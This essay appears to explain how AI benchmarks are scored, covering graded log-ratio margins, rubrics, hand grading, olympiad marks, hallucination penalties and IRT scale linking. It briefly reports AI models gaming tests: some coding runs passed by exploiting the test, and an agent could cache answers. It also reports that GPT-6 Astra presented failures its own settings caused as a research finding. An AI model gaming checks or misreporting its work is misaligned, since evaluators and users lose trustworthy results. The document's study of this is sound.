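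Giving partial credit to programs that fell short of the human reference, with no extra credit for beating it, still produced a single group. A score that was pass/fail up to the reference but gave credit for the margin above it restored all three groups, so the information lost by pass/fail scoring was above the reference. With only 40 tasks, the existence of more than one group is more certain than the exact number. When Dong and colleagues resampled the tasks, the graded score produced at least two groups 99.6% of the time, while pass/fail always produced one.

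### Deriving the log-ratio score

A graded score needs two fixed points on each task, a baseline that scores 0 and the reference, which scores 1. If the task is to make a program faster, the baseline could be the original program and the reference an expert's faster version.

Dong and colleagues start from the idea that changing the unit, say from seconds to milliseconds, should not change the score. The score can then depend only on the ratio of the result to the baseline. Call that ratio x and the credit for it f(x). They also want credit to add up when improvements combine. Making a program twice as fast, and then five times faster again, makes it ten times faster overall, so the credits for 2 and 5 should add up to the credit for 10:

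f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

If y equals x, this becomes f(x²) = 2f(x), and repeating the step gives f(xⁿ) = n × f(x). Every doubling of speed therefore earns the same credit, whatever the starting point. The only continuous functions that meet this condition are multiples of the logarithm, f(x) = k × log x. Since the reference has to score 1, k must be 1 / log(reference / baseline), which gives

score = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

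A solution that does no better than the baseline scores 0, and the score for each task is capped at 3. A solution that fails the acceptance check, which Dong and colleagues call the gate, also scores 0, however fast it is. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose the baseline program takes 100 seconds, the reference takes 10, and the passing mark is 10. System A's program takes 8 seconds and system B's takes 2. Using base-10 logarithms, A scores log(8/100) / log(10/100) = 1.10 and B scores log(2/100) / log(10/100) = 1.70. The table compares this with a linear score, which measures how far the result has moved from the baseline to the reference:

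| | Running time | Pass/fail | Linear score from seconds | Linear score from speed-up | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 s | Fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference | 10 s | Pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| System A | 8 s | Pass | 1.02 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| System B | 2 s | Pass | 1.09 | 5.44 | 1.70 |

When run time is measured in seconds, the linear score compresses the differences between programs that are faster than the reference, and even a program that took no time at all would score only 1.11. When the same results are expressed as speed-ups (12.5-fold for A and 50-fold for B), the linear score stretches the differences so much that one task could dominate the average. The log-ratio is the same whether the tester uses seconds or speed-ups.

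A few tasks dominate the total linear score on ALE-Bench, where the contest score on one problem spans four orders of magnitude. Just 5% of the tasks supplied 79% of that total, but the same tasks supplied only 11% under the log-ratio.

The derivation depends mainly on the additivity condition, because the linear score is also independent of the unit. Whether to accept the condition depends on the purpose of the score. It gives a cut from 100 seconds to 10 the same credit as a cut from 10 to 1, although the first saves 90 seconds and the second only nine. That is reasonable for comparing skill at optimisation, but someone who pays for processor time should care about the seconds saved, so the linear score in seconds is more useful to them.

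The cap of 3 is a convention. In the example, a program would reach it at 0.1 seconds. Dong and colleagues report that the cap affected only 4% of ALE-Bench runs and that changing or removing it left the tie groups unchanged. Their table is slightly inconsistent with this, since it shows that removing the cap merges two tie groups into one among models released by the end of 2025. The difference between the underlying scores is tiny, so even a very small difference in scores can change the number of tie groups.

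### Raising the bar instead

When a pass/fail test stops separating the leaders, its designers usually make it harder. ALE-Bench offers a way to test this remedy on fixed tasks, because the contest scores show who would have passed at any bar. Dong and colleagues took 46 models released by the end of 2025 and 95 later ones, and compared several scoring rules on the top ten of each set:

| Scoring rule | Tie groups, earlier top ten | Tie groups, later top ten | Models scoring zero on every task (earlier / later) |
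|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% / 0% |
| Pass at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% / 73% |
| Pass at the bar that best separates the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% / 0% |
| A different bar for each task, which half the earlier models pass | 1 | 1 | 4% / 0% |
| Six bars per task | 2 | 3 | 0% / 0% |
| Log-ratio, capped at 3 | 2 | 3 | 0% / 0% |

If a solution must match the contest winner to pass, the scores separate the best of the later models, but most models score zero. A passing mark chosen for the earlier models gives the later ones the same score. Item response theory predicts both results, because a single passing mark is informative only about systems that reach it some of the time. Using six passing marks per task works well because it approximates a continuous score.

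Dong and colleagues had to estimate the release dates of 63 of the later models, though the 32 with verifiable dates gave the same result of three tie groups against one. A more important weakness is that the experiment changed only the passing mark, while a real new version of a benchmark adds new tasks.

New tasks can separate systems well. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from the coding-agent company Cognition, lists scores for seven models, two of which Cognition trained, on two versions of Terminal-Bench. Scores run from 81.5% to 92.8% on version 2.1 and from 7.6% to 57.9% on version 4. The order also changes, with Cognition's SWE-2 dropping from first place to fourth and GPT-6 Astra rising from third to first. The claim that a higher bar only moves the problem therefore applies to a stricter passing mark on the same tasks, but not to harder tasks.

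Harder versions of a benchmark make results difficult to compare over time. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model. In a typical card, only a third of the results on agent tasks could be compared with those for the same developer's previous flagship model. Fixing and dating each task's baseline and reference would keep successive versions on one scale. On ALE-Bench, re-running three older agents linked an old half of the tasks to a harder half almost as accurately as re-running every old model.

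A harder version of a benchmark can still fail to measure how far a solution exceeds the passing mark. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that requires a program that compares graphs at least 5,000 times faster than a standard one. A program that is 4,900 times faster fails, and one that is 50,000 times faster gets the same mark as one that just meets the target.

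### Recovering the discarded numbers

Dong and colleagues next collected some of the numbers that Terminal-Bench 2.0 measures and discards. They re-ran 13 tasks, changing the tests only by adding one or two lines of code per task to print the measured quantity. Four models attempted each task three times, using the same scaffold. The 156 runs cost about $115.

Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail scoring, and only GPT-5.3-Codex scored differently. The printed numbers differed widely among the tied three. On a portfolio-optimisation task, all their runs passed, but the median speed-up was 10.9-fold for Opus and 1.3-fold for the other two. On a task to recover a neural network, the median squared error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60.

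These differences did not produce a convincing new ranking. A test using the printed quantities separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass/fail separated three. The additional pair was Opus and Gemini, with a p-value of 0.031. The difference between them disappeared when the analysis included only passing runs, so it depended partly on the failures.

Dong and colleagues consider the evidence on individual tasks more robust, but three runs per model is a small sample. Even if all three of one model's runs beat all three of another's, an exact permutation test gives p = 0.10. An eightfold difference in speed is hard to dismiss as luck, but confirming smaller differences would take more runs.

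Two GPT-5.3-Codex runs that had cheated, passing by exploiting the test rather than doing the task, also stood out in the printed numbers. In a pass/fail record, they would have looked like ordinary successes.

### Why cost needs its own column

Agents that pass the same tasks can also differ in cost and in how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) they use. Six of the agents in the tied top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 recorded their token use, and their median use per run differed by a factor of 7.3. Dong and colleagues could calculate costs for four of them, and the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The agent with the lowest cost per run used the model with the highest price per token, so a buyer who compared only token prices would have been misled.

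Cost per accepted solution separated four of five priced neighbouring pairs in the leading tie group on Terminal-Bench, and four of eight pairs on SWE-bench Verified. But between models in the same scaffold, cost differences mostly reflected token prices and how much the models wrote, so a price cut could reverse a result without any change in ability.

Combining quality and cost into a single score requires choosing how much weight to give cost. Suppose A's programs run twice as fast as B's and A costs three times as much to use. If the score is the logarithm of quality (here, speed) minus λ times the logarithm of cost, A leads when λ is below 0.63 and B leads when it is above. On ALE-Bench, moving λ from 0.5 to 2 reversed 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs. Among the later models, the combined score had a correlation of −0.35 with the human contest rating because it mainly rewarded low cost.

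Dong and colleagues therefore recommend reporting cost separately and stating the range of exchange rates over which a lead holds. A system that is both better and cheaper leads at every rate, so the buyer doesn't need to choose a rate.

### Where graded margins fail

ALE-Bench is the clearest success for graded margins, and the other benchmarks with continuous results are much less encouraging. MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. SWE-fficiency asks agents to speed up real software projects, AlgoTune asks them to speed up numerical programs, and METR's tasks are mostly software work:

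| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tie groups by pass/fail | Tie groups with credit only up to the reference | Tie groups by graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | Not available |

A graded margin adds little when pass/fail already separates the leaders. On MLE-bench, it made them harder to tell apart. The saturation index, which is near 1 when the leaders are within noise of each other, rose from 0.10 by pass/fail to 0.73 by graded score. Competition metrics sometimes produce extreme values, and a few of these can outweigh consistent differences on the other tasks. On SWE-fficiency, partial credit for runs that fell short of the expert produced more separation than credit for beating the expert.

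The way a benchmark combines its results also affects how well it separates models. SWE-fficiency's official score is a harmonic mean, so small values dominate it. Suppose an agent speeds up three programs fourfold and slows a fourth to a tenth of its original speed. The harmonic mean is 0.37. If the agent doubles its three good results to eightfold, the mean rises only to 0.39. The official score put all seven models in one tie group, while a pass/fail mark on the same runs separated them into four groups.

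A weak reference solution can distort the scores. On one SWE-fficiency task, the expert's version was only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without a cap, a program twice as fast as the original would score about 690 on that task, and Dong and colleagues calculate that the task would account for a third of the benchmark's total score. The cap of 3 limits this distortion but doesn't make the task useful, because a 0.3% improvement would receive the maximum score, and ordinary variation in timing could produce that much. They exclude such tasks from their analysis, keeping only the 430 of 498 on which the expert's speed-up was at least 1.2-fold.

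If many runs reach the cap, the score can't distinguish between them. That happened on four of the re-run Terminal-Bench tasks, and Dong and colleagues recommend replacing the reference with a stronger one. Running times depend on the machine, so the tester has to time the baseline and the reference again on the same hardware as the new solutions.

When credit for speed has no upper limit, an agent can also score higher by exploiting the test further. A program that stores the answers to the test's inputs may look thousands of times faster than one that computes them. An agent that doesn't cheat may still sacrifice qualities the test doesn't measure, for example by writing a faster query that the next programmer can't understand. The acceptance check has to cover everything the user would refuse to give up, and writing such a check is often the hardest part of building the benchmark.

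Most coding tasks have no natural quantity to grade. Only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tests compare a number with a threshold. Dong and colleagues found no such tests in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from another benchmark. Designers can sometimes rewrite a task around a number, as in SWE-fficiency, where the task is to make software faster instead of fixing a bug. When they can't, someone has to judge how good the passing solutions are.

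### Grading code against a maintainer's standards

Cognition released FrontierCode in June 2026 as an attempt to turn a maintainer's judgement into a score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the original version, for which more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from their own projects. They also wrote a rubric for each task, with weighted criteria that cover correctness and things such as style, the quality of the agent's own tests, and whether the agent changed more code than necessary. Software checks some of the criteria and a language model checks the others.

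Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse code that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Like Dong and colleagues' method, this applies a gate and then grades the margin, but it uses judgements of quality instead of a measured number.

In one task, the agent had to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the solution failed a blocker because long warnings would be split between two places if someone later changed where the function sends its output. A maintainer might well object to that, though someone who only wanted working warnings would consider it a false failure.

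Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Eight models that had scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 now scored between 17.7% and 45.5%. The two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, remained close, at 45.5% and 42.8%.

Adding blockers can widen the score gaps between systems that haven't changed. Suppose one agent meets each blocker 99% of the time and another 95% of the time, independently. With 10 blockers per task, the agents meet every blocker on 90% and 60% of tasks. With 14, they do so on 87% and 49%, so the gap grows from 31 to 38 points. The wider gap is useful if every blocker is something a maintainer would insist on. But a solution that misses one of 14 blockers scores the same as an empty file, so the gate brings back some of the coarseness that the rubric was meant to remove.

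Cognition sells a coding agent and ranks its own models on the benchmark, which is a reason for caution. Version 2.0 shows no obvious sign of favouritism, since SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe these errors as false passes in one place and as all misclassifications in another. The tasks are private, which protects them from memorisation but makes the figure hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page gives that version the review label "Not enough info".

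### What a rubric score means

One way to check a rubric is to grade human solutions with it. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes rubrics for grading code without running it. The researchers graded 500 human-written reference patches, each against its own task's rubric, and the average score was 0.81 out of 1. Only 59 patches met every criterion, and 47 scored below 0.5.

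A low score could mean that the rubric required something unnecessary, the human patch had real shortcomings, or the judge made a mistake, and the averages alone don't show which. They do show that an agent with a score of 0.81 may be writing code as good as the code the projects accepted, and that a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 may partly reflect closer agreement with the rubric's author.

The same rubric can also rank agents differently by average score and by pass rate. On *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, a task passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no component falls below 3 out of 5. One agent ranked 17th of 19 by average score and eighth by pass rate. This can happen when an agent does some tasks very well and others badly. Suppose an agent scores 95% on half its tasks and 40% on the rest. It averages 67.5% and passes half of them, provided no component is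 too low. An agent that scores 80% on everything has a higher average but passes none. The pass rate is more useful to a buyer who would have to redo any imperfect work. If partly finished work saves time, the average is more useful.

Raising the cut-off to 95% on *EverydayBench* left only 7.4% of runs passing and made the ranking less stable. A stricter mark on a rubric, like a higher bar in a contest, leaves few successes to compare.

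Graders can also examine how an agent reached its solution. *AgentLens* (2026) scored 1,815 coding runs on the quality of the work process. Most passing runs scored between 50 and 75, with some as high as 95, while failing runs clustered around 30 to 40. The score includes a term for whether the run passed, which explains some of the difference between passing and failing runs but not the wide spread among passing runs. An agent that passed after a careless process may fail a similar task later, though a user who needs only this one solution has little reason to care how the agent found it.

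### Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks

Epoch AI has tested models on work that its own employees do, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Employees grade the results by the standards they apply to one another's work. The first full round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

In that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't make them 65% of the way to replacing an employee, because the criteria they met may have been the easier ones. Every submission would have needed revision or rejection if a person had handed it in. In one experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

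Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when people graded the models' work in the November round, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models in the round met the standard for employees.

An index can hide such a difference by averaging different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from the previous generation. Astra led Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. The hand-graded tasks also involve taste and judgement, which automatically graded benchmarks rarely measure.

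The 17-point gap is large, but with only 11 tasks it could be due to chance. It is statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences is below about 25 points. Differences of 30 or 40 points on single tasks would not be surprising when the work ranges from graphic design to data analysis. The result is a good reason for buyers to try both models on their own work, but it is weaker evidence that Fable would do better there.

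Hand-graded scores can saturate too. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its own work, so in this case the full mark reflected real ability at the task.

### Disagreement between graders, and the price of grading

FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours for the original 150. They did most of that work before the first model ran, and grading later models takes little effort. Epoch AI's approach needs less preparation per task, but people have to grade every new model's work. Reporting a number that a test already measures takes almost no work compared with either approach.

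RAND, a research organisation, compared grading methods and found that a language model with a single rubric sometimes matched or beat non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. However, non-expert accuracy is a low standard for judging near-perfect work. Breaking the rubric into separate criteria made the grading less accurate, which is a reason to test a long list of criteria before relying on it.

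Expert graders often disagree. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, an unsigned online note, reports 71% agreement between expert graders of complex work and 66% agreement between an automated grader and the experts. In both cases, agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a person's. The automated grader, based on GPT-5, also agreed less with the experts when it judged strong OpenAI models. The source is weak, but the pattern is plausible and would make grading least reliable for the strongest systems.

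Disagreement of this size also compresses differences between systems. Suppose graders choose the better of two outputs, and each independently chooses correctly about 82% of the time. Two graders will then agree about 71% of the time. If system A's work is better than B's in 60% of cases, a single grader will prefer A in about 56.5% of them, so a ten-point lead over an even split shrinks to 6.5 points. Taking the majority vote of three graders raises the lead to 8.4 points but requires three times as many judgments.

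## Exams: partial credit, harder questions and common scales

Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, so graders of mathematics exams disagree less than graders of code or writing. Exam scores still produce ties, however. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school pupils six problems, each graded from zero to seven points. There are 262,144 possible sets of marks but only 43 possible totals, so contestants with different marks often get the same total.

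According to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), three members of the UK team scored 22 points, one short of a silver medal:

| Contestant | Marks on problems 1 to 6 | Total | Sum of squared marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7, 0, 0, 7, 7, 1 | 22 | 148 |
| Second | 7, 1, 0, 7, 6, 1 | 22 | 136 |
| Third | 7, 1, 0, 7, 7, 0 | 22 | 148 |

The last column shows the sum of squared marks, a tie-break proposed in 2015 that Myers (2026) mentions but does not analyse in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*. Squaring favours complete solutions, since one full solution adds 49, while a 4 and a 3 on two problems add only 25. Here it would put the second contestant last for losing one point on problem 5 and leave the other two tied, because they have the same marks on different problems.

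The medal cutoffs at the International Mathematical Olympiad depend on how all the contestants score that year. At most half of them can receive medals, unless two-thirds of the jury agree to more, and the target ratio of gold to silver to bronze is 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore gets gold. The Olympiad's *Results* page shows that the gold cutoff has ranged from 24 to 35 points since 2000. It was 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, so medals from different years are a poor way to compare AI systems.

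Totals also cluster at multiples of seven. In 2025 the jury gave 72 golds, although the 1:2:3 ratio called for about 54. Myers calculated that no higher cutoff would have come closer to that target, which means that at least 37 of the 72 scored exactly 35, the total for five complete solutions and nothing on the sixth problem.

### Two systems on 35, then several on 42

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported 35 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, but only Google DeepMind's score was official. The IMO graded Google DeepMind's solutions (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the IMO's president confirmed the total (Dawn, 2025). OpenAI did not enter the contest and evaluated its own model, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). If an official grader had taken off one point, OpenAI's system would have fallen below the gold line.

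The two systems also got the same mark on every problem, so no tie-break based on marks could have separated them. Willison notes that both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6, on which only 6 of the 630 human contestants got full marks.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) traces the tie to the choice of problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems in steps of five, up to 50. He rated the first five problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50. Any system that could reliably solve problems rated 25 but none rated 50 would have scored 35. The range of ability between those levels is wide enough to include DeepMind's 2024 system, AlphaProof, which had solved a problem rated 40. A sixth problem rated 35 or 40 might have broken the tie.

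In 2026, AI systems reached the maths Olympiad's maximum score of 42. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that the Chinese social media company RedNote did so with its model dots-note-3.0. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* adds that Huawei announced a perfect score for its own system. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 for each. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42.

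Easier problems probably don't explain the rise from 35 to 42, since the human gold-medal cutoff fell from 35 to 29 in the same year. But the perfect scores are weak evidence of how reliable each system is. A system that solves 61% of problems at this level has about a 5% chance of solving all six in one attempt.

The announced scores may also overrepresent good results. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* raised this kind of concern about the 2025 contest, noting that human contestants' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem. A company that evaluates its own system can withhold a bad result.

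### What partial credit adds

In principle, marks from zero to seven are much finer than pass/fail. In practice graders use only part of the scale. At the 28th ELMO (2026), a contest in the same format at a US training camp, 37 contestants received 222 marks:

| Mark | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times given | 73 | 26 | 33 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 73 |

Two-thirds of the marks were 0 or 7, and nobody got a 4 or 5. A proof usually either works, perhaps with a small gap, or lacks an essential idea. Partial credit mostly separated contestants who had made a start from those who had not. On problem 6, which nobody solved, it distinguished four contestants from the other 33. It cannot distinguish two systems that both write complete proofs.

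Partial credit is more useful for spotting systems that are about to improve. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released contests, found that the models it evaluated scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one problem and got substantial partial credit on two others. *MathArena* judged the gaps in those two proofs to be fairly minor and expected that models could soon close them. Pass/fail marking would have given those two proofs the same score as attempts in which the model made no progress.

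Small amounts of credit are harder to interpret. Epoch AI describes a 2025 US olympiad problem on which o3-mini received half a point out of seven for a largely incomplete solution that started in roughly the right direction. Epoch did not count this as meaningful progress.

Partial credit can add up to the same total as complete solutions. Suppose system A solves two problems completely, for 7 points each, and scores zero on the other four, while system B scores 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Both total 14, but B has not completed a proof. As with rubric scores, which system is better depends on whether partly finished work is useful. Anyone who needs complete proofs should count those first and use partial credit only to break ties.

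If an exam drops partial credit, someone has to decide how many flaws a passing proof may have. First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, counted a proof as correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, the same standard journals use to accept a paper with minor revisions. Some answers fell close to that line, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The best model in the June 2026 round scored 6 out of 10 (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). One changed verdict would have moved that score by ten percentage points. Even if no verdict were in doubt, the 95% interval for the model's true success rate would run from 26% to 88%.

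### Wrong answers and declined answers

On a test of facts, a system that doesn't know the answer can guess or say that it doesn't know. Plain accuracy treats the two the same. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, separates them in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + declined answers)

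The denominator is every question the system did not answer correctly, so the rate measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* In November it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* Opus and Astra ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort, so some of the differences may come from these settings.

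Suppose two systems each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and give no partly correct answers. Of the remaining 400 questions, the first system answers 236 (59%) wrongly and declines 164, while the second answers 16 (4%) wrongly and declines 384. Their accuracy is the same, but someone who can't check the answers should much prefer the second.

The rate can mislead when systems differ in accuracy, especially near the ceiling. A system that answers 990 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and never declines, has a hallucination rate of 100%. Another that answers 500 correctly and 50 wrongly, and declines 450, has a rate of 10%, although it makes five times as many errors. A system that declined everything would have a perfect rate of zero. The first system's rate is also based on only ten questions.

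A penalty for wrong answers combines both kinds of information. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs c points and a declined one scores zero, then answering with a chance p of being right gains p − c(1 − p) points on average. Answering pays off when

p > c / (1 + c)

Artificial Analysis's overall index for the test uses c = 1, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Under that rule, the two systems with 600 correct answers would score 364 and 584, and the system with 990 would beat the one with 500 by 980 to 450. For a drug-dosing reference, where a wrong answer does far more harm than a missing one, c = 9 might be more suitable. A system should then answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

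### How long a harder tier lasts

Penalties and partial credit don't distinguish between systems that answer every question correctly. A tier of harder questions can help, but how its designers choose those questions affects what the scores mean.

One method is to keep only questions that current models fail. Phan and colleagues (2025) did this for *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has 2,500 questions. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that several leading models would answer incorrectly. About 13,000 succeeded and went to expert review. The first models tested on the finished exam scored under 10%.

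This filter lowers the scores of the models used for filtering, because a question that a model would answer correctly half the time gets in if the model happens to fail it once. It also concentrates errors in the answer key, since even a perfect model fails a question with a wrong key. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, those 3,500 would have made up 27% of the questions sent to the reviewers. That may help explain why the physicists in Ansari and colleagues' audit rejected so many of the exam's physics questions.

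FrontierMath relies on mathematicians' judgement of difficulty instead. Its Tiers 1 to 3 start from hard university-level problems, and Tier 4 adds 50 research-level ones. This approach avoids tying the test to particular models' weaknesses, but problems that are hard for people aren't always hard for AI. Even Tier 4 saturated quickly, though corrections to the answer key account for part of the rise in scores.

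The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people can solve but that models mostly can't when the test is released. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. When it came out in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Scores on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, rose more slowly, from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for Astra eighteen months later.

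Astra's 100% came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, almost nine points behind Claude Fable 5.2's 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The adapted setup therefore raised Astra's score by 29.7 points, more than three times the gap between the two models. Comparing the best published scores would put Astra 21 points ahead.

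Neither comparison settles which model is better. The standard setup treats the models alike but may happen to suit one of them better. The adapted setup is closer to what a customer gets from a model with well-designed software around it, but a fair comparison would need an equally good adaptation for Fable. The tier still leaves some room for improvement on the standard setup, since both models miss at least a fifth of the available score.

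### Linking an old test to a new one

Scores on a new tier aren't comparable with old ones unless something connects the two tests. Designers can reuse some items from the old test or have some systems take both. Reused items may have leaked into training data, which makes them look easier than they were. Having the same systems take both tests avoids that problem, but it is possible only while their developers still make them available.

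Suppose system A takes both tests, B takes only the old one and C takes only the new one:

| System | Old test (200 items) | New test (100 items) | Ability on the old test's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | Not taken | 2.20 |
| A | 95% | 40% | 2.94 |
| C | Not taken | 70% | 4.20 |

The calculation uses the Rasch model and assumes that all items within a test are equally hard. The old items are assigned a difficulty of zero, so a system's ability equals its log-odds on the old test. A's log-odds are 2.94 on the old test and −0.41 on the new one, so the new items are 3.35 logits harder. C's score of 70% on the new test is 0.85 in log-odds, and adding 3.35 puts C at 4.20 on the old scale.

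C would therefore have scored about 98.5% on the old test, leading A by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 30 points on the new test. On the linked scale, the gap is 1.25 logits in both cases.

C also leads B by 2.0 logits, although they never took the same test. This estimate combines four noisy scores, including both of A's, and its 95% margin is about ±1.0 logits. If A had passed 199 of the old items instead of 190, the margin would have been about ±2.1. Designers should therefore introduce a harder tier while some systems still score in the middle of the old one. Testing several systems on both tiers also reduces the noise and provides a check, since each system should give about the same estimate of the difference in difficulty.

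### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to many tests at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, using about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, few of which had taken all the same tests. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Researchers can compare old and new models through a chain of models in which each shares some benchmarks with the next.

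Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch fits all three together and publishes a 90% credible interval for each model. The index has no maximum, and Epoch fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

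GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had overall values of 166 and 164. ARC-AGI, the first test in that series, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so the formula predicts scores of 98.7% for Astra and 98.0% for Fable. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 165, it predicts 55% and 45%.

The slope also gives a rough idea of how long a tier will last. The index rose by about 16 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or roughly 15 a year. With ARC-AGI's slope, a model needs to gain 13 points to go from 20% to 80%, which would take leading models about ten months at that rate. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, is equally difficult but has a slope of only 0.08, so the same rise in score would take 35 points, or more than two years.

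A shallow slope involves a trade-off, which *A benchmark is a sensor* explains in terms of items. A test whose items are all equally hard is very sensitive to differences at one level but detects almost none elsewhere. Varying the difficulty widely covers a larger range but leaves only a few items at each level, so the test needs more items for the same precision.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that Epoch refits the index's whole statistical model when new results arrive, so an AI system's value can change without any new test of that system. Values from different versions of the index may not be comparable. An online note titled *Epoch AI* says that Anthropic has built an internal version with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and that too few results connect it to the public index to compare their values.

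### Does a single ability explain the scores?

All of these scales assume that one number describes how able a system is. Suppose system A passes 98 of 100 mathematics items and 82 of 100 coding items, while system B passes 82 in mathematics and 98 in coding. Both pass 90% overall, so they would get the same rating on a single scale.

The subject scores contradict that. A leads by about 2.4 logits in mathematics and trails by as much in coding, and each gap is about three times its standard error. Differences in slope could make a gap larger on one test than on another, but they can't reverse it. If such reversals keep appearing on fresh items, describing each system will take at least two scores.

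Real models show reversals of this kind. GPT-6 Astra narrowly leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but trails it on software engineering. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four skills, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty fits both. A model with more skills will nearly always fit past scores better, so a stricter test is to hide some scores and see whether the four-skill model predicts them better than the single scale does. Estimating four skills also takes more data, because a benchmark that mainly measures coding adds little to the estimate of an AI system's mathematical skill.

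A single index is still useful for following broad progress over several years, when models tend to improve at most things. When two leading models are a couple of points apart, their individual strengths matter more, and the benchmarks closest to the intended work are more useful to a buyer.

### Choosing items during the test

Once designers know how hard each item is, they can give different systems different items. An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate of ability and picks the most informative item for that level. After each answer it updates the estimate and picks again, so a strong system soon stops getting easy items.

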